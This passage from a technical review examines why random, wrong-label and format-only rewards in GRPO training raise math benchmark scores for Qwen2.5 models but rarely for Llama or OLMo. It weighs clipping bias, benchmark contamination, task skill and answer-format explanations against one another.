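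The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Chandak and colleagues dispute the low starting score, and the figures changed between versions of the work. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's announcement from May 2025, reported gains of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random one. In the June paper, the random reward led by 7.6 points. Differences of a few points between the weaker rewards therefore mean little, but every version shows large gains from rewards that carry no correct information.

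Four of the ten models were from the Qwen2.5 family (a general model and a mathematics model at both 1.5B and 7B). Four were Llama models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the instruction-tuned version of each). The last two were OLMo-2-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on instructions. The next table gives MATH-500 results for four of the ten models, covering the five rewards and a sixth run that trained on a single question.

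| Model | Score before training | Changes across the six runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | +13.8 to +29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | +13.2 to +34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | About +7 in two runs, at most +0.4 in the other four |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.0 | +15.5 with true labels, at most +0.4 in the other five |

The two runs that helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appear to be the ones that used true labels and majority vote as rewards. These were also the only rewards that improved it on AIME. In the nine runs that did not help Llama or OLMo, the change ranged from +0.4 to −11.5 points, so some of this training lowered scores substantially.

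Models within a family usually responded alike. Wrong labels clearly improved all four Qwen models, while both OLMo models improved substantially only with true labels. The smaller models gained less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to show any benefit from them, whereas most other combinations of reward and Qwen2.5-Math model produced gains within 50. A researcher who tested only the four Qwen models could report that wrong labels work on all four, even though they worked in only one of the three families.

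Earlier training also affects how much a model improves. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on two instruction-tuned Qwen models and a Llama-based Tulu 3 model, all already trained with reinforcement learning. Almost no reward improved these models much, and even true labels did little for the two Qwen models. The large gains from spurious rewards therefore depend on the particular Qwen checkpoint as well as the model family.

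### Smaller gains on newer questions

The gains from spurious rewards were much smaller on questions that were newer than the models. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with true labels and about 10 with each of the format, wrong-label and random rewards. The AIME 2025 questions appeared after the release of all ten models. True labels kept a clear advantage on these questions, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A 4.5-point gain is little more than one extra correct answer out of 30. Shao and colleagues caution that differences under about 2 points may not be significant.

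Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with newly generated calculation problems that no model could have seen. Random and wrong rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B marginal and unstable improvements at most, and left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct below its starting score. With correct rewards, Qwen did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training, but Llama did not. The new problems thus removed most of Qwen's advantage under spurious rewards, but Qwen still learned more than Llama from correct ones.

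### Two published methods on other families

Shao and colleagues also re-tested two methods that other teams had introduced mainly with Qwen models. The first, test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. It rewards each response that agrees with the most common answer among the model's own responses, and that answer can change during training. The second, from the one-example paper, trains repeatedly on a single question with a correct label.

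Both methods worked consistently on the Qwen models, where they matched the results of training with true labels. With few exceptions, they gave no gain on Llama or OLMo.

The results on other families suggest that test-time reinforcement learning and training on one example both bring out something Qwen2.5 models can already do, and that neither dependably improves models from other families. Results from Qwen alone would have supported broader conclusions, namely that a language model can teach itself mathematics by using its own most common answer as the reward signal, and that one solved problem can replace a training set. The random-reward run weakens these conclusions even for Qwen, because training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards did.

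However, the re-tests were not equally fair to every model. For test-time reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and did not search extensively for better ones for the new models. For one-example training, they gave every model the same question, although the one-example paper suggests that different models may need different questions. They also left out a term that the original method used to encourage varied responses. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in the re-test, while the original team's released checkpoint scored 71.2%. If these choices caused the 16-point gap, they may also have hidden a gain on Llama. The re-tests show that the two methods do not transfer without adjustment, but tuned versions might still work.

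### Changing how a family responds

Llama's weak response to reinforcement learning can be changed. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same GRPO training on about 8,000 mathematics problems with correct rewards. Qwen improved substantially on everything from grade-school to competition problems, and its correct responses became steadily longer. Llama barely improved, and it got worse on GSM8K. It had learned to open with a boxed answer and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

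Two details of the set-up may have made Llama look worse, though neither explains why it fell into repetition. The training problems came from a collection that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had prepared for Qwen models, drawn from the three hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Wang and colleagues also tested the base models with solved examples in the prompt and the trained models without them, so the gains reflect both the training and the removal of the examples.

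Wang and colleagues then continued Llama's pretraining on different kinds of text, usually for 20 billion tokens each, and repeated the same reinforcement learning after each. Every run started from the same original model, so the runs differed only in the text used for the extra pretraining.

- MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully filtered set of mathematical web pages, led to much larger gains from reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus, another set of mathematical web pages, helped only slightly, and the model still fell into repetition.
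- Replacing a tenth of the text with short worked solutions added nothing by itself. With a further 1% of instruction-following examples, the trained model pulled ahead after about 200 steps.
- Long worked solutions, which include checking and backtracking, raised the final scores considerably. They also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and a rapid growth in response length.

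To make the final OctoThinker models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text. They then trained three versions of it on 20 billion more tokens each, using different worked solutions for each version. The first stage alone improved results by 10% to 20%. After reinforcement learning, the models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size across 14 mathematical benchmarks.

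OctoThinker shows that nothing fixed in Llama's design prevents it from learning by reinforcement. It also shows that a base model's score does not fully predict how much reinforcement learning will add, because the benefits of more mathematical text often appeared in standard tests only after that training. It does not identify what Qwen's pretraining data contained, since Alibaba has not published it, and the text that makes Llama behave more like Qwen may not resemble that data.

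The SimpleRL-Zoo project shows that other families can also improve without extra pretraining. In 2025 Zeng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with correct rewards to ten base models: six from Qwen2.5, two from Mistral, one from Llama and one from DeepSeek. Accuracy rose substantially for most models, including ones outside the Qwen family. Zeng and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of the questions and the treatment of answer formats to suit the model, which may help to explain why Llama did better in this study than in the OctoThinker comparison.

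The project also reported gains on subjects outside mathematics, but Lyu's tests of its checkpoints showed that such gains depend heavily on the extractor. Ranking families by how well their gains carry over to other subjects would require one reliable extractor for all of them.

### Replications on other checkpoints and newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024, and later studies only partly confirm the contrast between Qwen and other families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, to give incorrect answers and found large gains across six benchmarks. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low under the same training. This extends the original finding to a newer generation of Qwen, but the study didn't test a new family.

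Results from the OLMo family suggest that a model's response to random rewards depends on how far along the checkpoint is in pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of public OLMo-2-7B checkpoints for 500 steps, some with correct rewards and some with random ones, on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of main pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The Allen Institute then moved to mid-training, a shorter stage on selected and more task-focused text. Only 5 billion tokens into this stage, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four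 ended, on average, close to their starting score.

Even among 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. One flat run on one OLMo 2 checkpoint therefore cannot establish that random rewards have no effect on the family. The results of Mao and colleagues do not contradict the flat OLMo curves of Shao and colleagues, who used another checkpoint and harder problems, but they do weaken those curves as evidence about the whole family.

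Mao and colleagues found that correct rewards also became effective first in OLMo-3-7B, but large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training than they had in OLMo 2. SmolLM2-1.7B, a Hugging Face model, gained substantially from correct rewards but little from random ones at every checkpoint they tested. Their main results do not cover Google's Gemma models.

At least one other study, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi compare this finding with those of Shao and colleagues and consider the disagreement unresolved, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of GRPO's clipping rule. Researchers can therefore no longer safely use Llama or OLMo as a control on the assumption that random rewards cannot improve them.

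### Why so many studies use one family

Qwen2.5 models are convenient for this research because they are free to download, come in many sizes and improve readily under reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B as their main model partly because earlier papers had used it so often. They name ten recent papers that centre on it, but they describe the list as incomplete, and it does not show what share of papers in the field do so.

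Some studies acknowledge the problem. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two reasoning tasks and warns that its conclusions may not hold for other families or sizes. Shao and colleagues have also made their advice firmer. In June 2025 they wrote that future work "should possibly be validated on diverse models". The revised abstract stresses the importance of this validation, and a summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026 recommends adding runs with spurious rewards as a control.

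A study can also settle on one family after trying several. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) examines how models trained to invert functions fail on new kinds of function. The study excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved only 27.1% of the problems it had trained on, for lacking the basic skills. It kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because that model could learn the task and still had room to change its strategy.

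Excluding Llama is a sensible choice for studying how a capable model fails. But if many researchers leave models that train poorly out of their papers, the literature will make reinforcement learning look more uniform across families than it is. The study reports the Llama score and explains the exclusion, so readers can see that its conclusions apply to models that can already learn the task.

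## Why families respond differently: the competing explanations

Coin-flip rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points they added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score must have come from something the model already had. Researchers disagree about whether that was a useful habit, a memory of the test questions, or general skill at the task, and about how random rewards could bring it out.

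### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO has a built-in bias towards whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards are meaningless. Random rewards would therefore raise a model's score only if its strongest habit is associated with correct answers.

The bias comes from clipping, a rule that limits how far one batch of responses can change the model. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. At each update, it divides a token's current probability by the probability the token had when the model wrote the response. This ratio, *r*, starts at 1. A setting called ε, often 0.2, determines when clipping takes effect:

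1. In a response with a positive advantage, updates make each token more likely. A token stops contributing once *r* rises above 1 + ε.
2. In a response with a negative advantage, updates make each token less likely. A token stops contributing once *r* falls below 1 − ε.
3. Random rewards produce positive and negative advantages equally often, so between the two limits their effects cancel on average.
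4. Above the upper limit only the negative advantages still count, and the average push is downward. Below the lower limit only the positive ones count, and the average push is upward.

The limits are proportional to the starting probability, so they affect likely and unlikely tokens differently:

| Probability when the model wrote the token | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
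| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token at 0.85 never reaches its upper limit, and the downward push never applies to it. The push does apply to the token at 0.02 once its probability has risen by only 0.004. Over many updates, probability should therefore shift from unlikely tokens to likely ones. This argument covers one token at a time, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the limits on the alternatives matter too. Only an experiment can show how large the overall effect is.

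*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, tested the bias on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, such as two slot machines, and receives a reward each time. GRPO drifted towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not. The test involves no language or mathematics, so the bias must come from the algorithm. It may not come from clipping alone, because GRPO also rescales rewards within each group. When Oertell and colleagues trained language models on random rewards, GRPO and PPO sometimes raised reasoning scores considerably and sometimes lowered them, while two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left them about the same.

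Shao and colleagues identify a habit of "code reasoning" in Qwen2.5-Math, which means writing a solution as Python-like code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and training with spurious rewards raised the share above 90%. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

By these figures, a switch to code can explain only part of the gain. The figures reproduce the model's starting score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 is 49.4. If every answer used code and code answers stayed as accurate as before, the score would rise to 60.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards. Even this may be an overestimate, because the model might choose code mainly for questions that suit it.

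Code also fails to explain the gains of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B. *Mirage or Method?* reports how often this model used code on MATH-500 after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Answers with code (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.1 | 40.8 |
| Correct | 12.4 | 71.0 |
| Random | 94.2 | 57.5 |
| Incorrect | 28.1 | 57.0 |
| Format only | 96.7 | 55.3 |

Random and incorrect rewards raised the score by almost the same amount, although code became slightly more common with random rewards and much rarer with incorrect ones. Shao and colleagues likewise found that the general-purpose model improved mainly by moving away from code.

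Code is only their example of a habit, so these results do not refute the broader idea that GRPO amplifies habits. But that idea is hard to test unless researchers name the habit before training, because they can otherwise attribute any gain to some habit and any failure to the lack of one. Clipping is most relevant to random rewards. As Mao and colleagues point out, rewards for wrong answers still depend on checking the answer, and format rewards depend on what the response contains, so both can teach the model something directly.

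Mao and colleagues also report that the effect of random rewards depends on the training questions. Qwen2.5-Math improved after training on mathematics problems. After training on WildChat, a broad collection of user conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. This fits the idea that random rewards strengthen whatever the model does in response to its training prompts.

### Memorized test questions

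*Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Mirage or Method?* reach opposite conclusions about contamination. The first, by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, argues that Qwen2.5 saw many benchmark questions during pretraining and that random rewards help it retrieve the answers. If so, the gains from random rewards should disappear on questions the model cannot have seen.

Like Tu and colleagues, they tested for memorization by asking models to complete partial questions. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given its first 60%.

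| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer from the same fragments of MATH-500 questions 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's rate was 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen saw the MATH-500 questions in pretraining.

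A low score on this test is weaker evidence that a model is clean, because later training can make a model less likely to continue a question. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base reproduced 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but the version with further training reproduced 5.8%. A chat template has a similar effect, and cut the share of 60% fragments that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly from 53.6% to 20.2%.

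Contamination means that the model could have retrieved memorized answers, but it doesn't show that random rewards made it do so. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping links random rewards to retrieval. Memorized answers have high probabilities, like the 0.85 token in the earlier example, so clipping favours them. In unfamiliar arithmetic, the relevant tokens often have probabilities near 0.5, and the upward and downward pushes on them mostly cancel. This version of the contamination account therefore depends on the same mechanism as the habit account.

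Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on RandomCalculation, a new set of arithmetic problems they generated. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take up to 20 steps to evaluate. The team trained models on 700 problems of a given length and held out another 300 for validation.

The answers often have many decimal places, so the models would rarely earn a reward for an exact match. The "correct" reward was therefore graded. For a model's answer *a* and a true answer *b*, it was

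reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |*b*| to avoid division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586.0004, an answer of 8,586 earns almost 1, while 8,580 earns about 0.5. On problems of both 5 and 10 steps, only this reward led to steady improvement, and a reward that favoured wrong answers quickly destroyed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance.

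This result supports the contamination account, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Its problems involve a different kind of mathematics, its reward for good answers is graded, and the models find its long calculations difficult. Qwen's small gains from random and incorrect rewards also faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10, although both lengths were equally new. Difficulty therefore also matters, as expected under the competence account.

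Qwen's responses before and after random-reward training had a text-overlap score of 0.60 on MATH-500, compared with about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues take the higher overlap as a further sign of recall. This evidence is weaker than the completion test, because a model that knows a standard method might also write similar solutions each time.

### Looking for memories inside the network

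*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published in January 2026, looked for retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It first tracked perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. During training with incorrect rewards, the Qwen model became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both.

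The study then examined "leaked" questions, which the model had answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward. It restored the original weights of the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as a store of facts, in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change left accuracy on LiveMathBench at 70%.

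The layers clearly matter for MATH-500, but calling questions "leaked" assumes much of what the study sets out to show. A question would also count as leaked if the model solved it for the first time because it had learned to finish its answer or put it in a box. The original model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions in this test, even though the definition requires it to have got them wrong. Which questions count as leaked must therefore depend partly on chance or on the test conditions.

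A more selective test weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only for questions that a detector flagged because they seemed to trigger retrieval. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers and nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. This is good evidence that some of the gain on MATH-500 depends on a pathway that the model does not use on the newer benchmarks. But 85% of the newly correct answers stayed correct, so either the intervention was too weak to block retrieval or most of the gain had another source.

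Two other results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. The study also counts Minerva Math as contaminated, partly because spurious rewards raised scores on it so much. But in the completion test by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva questions. The large gain on Minerva suggests either that the completion test missed some memorization or that large gains do not require memorization.

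### Skill at the task

In *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Haoze Wu and colleagues argue that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure how good the model is by pass@k, reasoning that a model that finds the answer in some of its attempts needs only light training to find it more often. If they are right, Llama should benefit from random rewards on a task it does well, and Qwen should not benefit on a task it does badly.

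Haoze Wu and colleagues trained both models on mathematics for the mathematical tests and on SynLogic-Easy, a set of synthetic puzzles, for the logical ones. They classed each combination of model and test as strong or weak. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning from rules rather than stored knowledge. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks. These are the scores before and after training:

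| Model and test | Class | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
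| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | Weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | Weak | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 |

The results on Operation are the best evidence for this account. Both models improved with random rewards and with incorrect ones. In the completion test, the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models reproduced none of the questions exactly. Llama used no code on Operation before or after training with spurious rewards, so code reasoning cannot explain its gain. Correct rewards, by contrast, raised the score in every row of the table, for strong and weak models.

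Llama showed the same pattern with test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its score rose from 60.4% to 83.6% on Operation but stayed at 0.8% on SynLogic. Before training, the most common answer among 16 responses was correct for 73.6% of the Operation questions and only 1.5% of the SynLogic ones. This suggests the method can work on Llama if Llama's most common answer is usually right.

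Other results fit this explanation less well. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual, where both are classified as strong. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, although Qwen could solve almost none of the puzzles in one attempt. The classification is also hard to apply elsewhere, because Haoze Wu and colleagues base it on pass@k over many attempts but give no numerical cut-off. It can't be inferred from starting scores either, since Qwen counts as strong on Counterfactual, where it starts at 17.2%, and weak on BBH, where it starts at 45.2%.

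Answer format may also account for some of the gains. A model that often finds the correct answer but seldom states it in a form the extractor can read would have a low initial score and a high pass@k, which is the pattern Qwen shows on Operation. Llama's gain on Operation was 8.8 points with random rewards and 8.4 with a reward for format alone. Rescoring the saved responses with a lenient extractor, as Lyu did for other models, would show how much of the gains came from correct answers the models weren't already producing before training.

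Even if format does not contribute to Qwen's gain on MATH-500, the benchmark cannot distinguish skill from memorization, because memorizing a question raises a model's pass@k just as learning to solve it does.

### Training without clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, from December 2025, challenges the claims that the gains come from clipping and that they require contamination. It repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. The unclipped runs often improved, which they should not have done if clipping caused the gains, and some of the clipped runs got worse. Tighter clipping, with ε at 0.15 or 0.1, made little difference to the final result. Some runs failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 at every setting.

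The paper also calculated how large the clipping effect could be. In these runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and with typical settings the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't settle whether clipping matters, because the two parts can build up differently. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in random directions and tends to cancel, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates, so one that is a seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates. The successful unclipped runs are therefore better evidence than the calculation.

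Clipping clearly affected entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Entropy fell with clipping, making the model more predictable, and rose without it. Scores sometimes improved in both cases and sometimes fell in both, so making a model more confident is not enough to make it more accurate.

The paper's own explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. If *n* of 16 responses are correct, the total signal for those responses is the sum of their rewards, each minus the group's average. With correct rewards, this total is *n*(16 − *n*)/16, or 3 when *n* = 12. The paper shows that random rewards reduce the total by *n*(16 − *n*)/16 on average, and that the reduction varies less when nearly all the responses are correct. This helps explain why strong models have steadier training curves.

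It does not explain why their scores rise. The average reduction equals the entire original signal, so random rewards leave correct responses with an average signal of zero, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 loses as much as a model with 14. The paper adds that a strong model's losses come more from failing to reward correct responses than from rewarding wrong ones, but this does not change the average.

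### How far the non-Qwen results reach

*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes its results as covering the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families. But QwQ-32B also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the only model from elsewhere is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and the score collapsed at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping.

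This is a counterexample to the idea that random rewards help only models pretrained by Alibaba. It is weaker evidence about contamination, because the paper is inconsistent about it. The main text states that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, while an appendix uses the Llama family as an uncontaminated comparison.

The starting score of 65.6% also looks low. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% on the same benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and distilled reasoning models often write long solutions. Part of the 11-point gain could therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. Retesting the checkpoints with a longer limit would show whether it does.

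The paper's results suggest that model strength may matter. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even though it may also be contaminated. When the training questions came from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving much, while QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved early in training. But these models also differ in size, training history and response length, so the results do not isolate the effect of strength.

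### Which results separate the explanations

Models improved without clipping, which is the strongest evidence that clipping is not a necessary cause. The strongest evidence that contamination is not a necessary cause is that models improved on Operation, whose questions they could not reproduce. Some mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B also gained from random rewards on newly generated word problems. Code reasoning cannot be the general cause either, because Qwen2.5-7B improved while using less code and Llama improved while using none.

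None of these results rules out an effect of clipping, contamination or code on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score. Several causes, including the chat template's effect on the starting score, could have contributed to the same 21.4-point gain. Skill at the task explains the widest range of results, but it is the least specific explanation, and it doesn't explain how random rewards turn occasional success into regular success.

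Comparing the studies directly is difficult because their training differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Training questions | Learning rate | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | DeepScaleR | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | ε of 0.2; prompt does not ask for a box |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | DeepScaleR or past AIME questions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Clipping on or off; prompt asks for a box |
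| *Mirage or Method?* | DeepScaleR or SynLogic-Easy | 10⁻⁶ | Upper ε of 0.28, lower ε of 0.2 |
| Oertell and colleagues | MATH | 10⁻⁷ | 1,024-token limit; smaller batches |

*Mirage or Method?* takes its higher upper clipping limit from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. As Interconnects explains, DAPO's developers raised the limit because ordinary clipping made it too hard for unlikely tokens to become more common. The results on Operation therefore come from training with a weaker form of the bias that Shao and colleagues describe. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains, but this may reflect weaker training, since they used a tight length limit and one fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate.

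Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, but they find two points of agreement among the studies: a model's existing tendencies can outweigh a bad reward, and almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary one possible cause at a time within a single model. Researchers could start with an OLMo checkpoint, since the Allen Institute publishes the training text, and write a large set of new mathematics questions. They would include a random half of the questions, with solutions, in a short period of extra pretraining and keep the other half out. The two halves would be equally difficult, so any difference between them would come from exposure.

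The researchers would then train copies of this model with random rewards on other questions, with clipping in some runs and without it in others. They would record pass@k beforehand and name in advance any habit they expected training to amplify. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Clipping amplifies a habit | Gains with clipping and none without, mainly in answers that adopt the habit |
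| The model retrieves memorized answers | Gains only on the half it saw in pretraining |
| The model is already good at the task | Gains on both halves, on the kinds of question where pass@k was already high |
| Training repairs format or template problems | Gains on both halves that disappear with a suitable prompt and a lenient extractor |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, if the seen half improved by 15 points and the unseen half by 5, memory would account for about 10 points, and one or more of the other explanations would account for the remaining 5.

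The experiment would need many runs both with and without clipping, because with only one of each, chance could easily make clipping look essential or irrelevant. Some of the Qwen runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation* failed to improve, as did some of Mao and colleagues' OLMo runs. To reduce this problem, Mao and colleagues describe giving two learners identical responses and identical random rewards. Training the clipped and unclipped copies this way would rule out luckier rewards as the cause of any difference between them.

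## Higher scores and new abilities: choosing the baseline

Most explanations of the random-reward gains imply that Qwen could already do more than its first score showed. How much more researchers find in a starting model depends partly on how hard they look. A correctly measured baseline is the starting model's score with a prompt it can follow, enough tokens to finish, and an extractor that finds its answers. For an elicited baseline, researchers also try to bring out what the starting model can do. They may search for a better prompt, allow many attempts, or train the model lightly.

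The right baseline depends on the claim.

| Claim about the training | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|
| The trained model is better to use than the starting model | The starting model, correctly measured |
| The training was worth its cost | The starting model after similar spending on prompts or extra attempts |
| The training added an ability the model lacked | The starting model after the strongest elicitation anyone has found |

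Supporting the first claim doesn't require a search for clever prompts. The third is much harder to support, because a single prompt that brings out the ability would refute it.

### Two fixed tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma. The weights did not change, and each model's two tokens were the same for every question. The table gives pass@1, estimated from 32 responses per question.

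| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |

On MATH-500, the opening did about as well as reinforcement learning for both models. On AIME, this was still true for Qwen, but the trained Olmo model scored 12 points higher than the opening on one year's exam and 7 points higher on the other's. The Allen Institute released the trained Olmo model, while Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model themselves, for 300 steps on MATH problems.

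They found the openings without using any answer keys:

1. On 30 MATH training problems, list the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to write by itself.
2. Have the model write 16 responses to each problem after each opening.
3. Discard any opening that raises the share of responses without an answer by more than 10 points.
4. Choose the opening whose responses agree most, as measured by the entropy of their final answers.

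If all 16 responses to a problem give the same answer, the entropy is 0 bits. If they split evenly among four answers, it is 2 bits. Olmo's average was 1.46 bits with no opening and 0.44 with the chosen one. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, but it worked well here. When the researchers tried 500 two-token openings on MATH-500, the best scored only 1.1 points higher than the one they had chosen.

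The opening seems to work because of what followed similar words in the training text. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of that data and repeated the training. When the response started with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on the edited text scored 37.2%. In a third version, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The "Okay" opening then scored 0.2%, and in one published example the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given.

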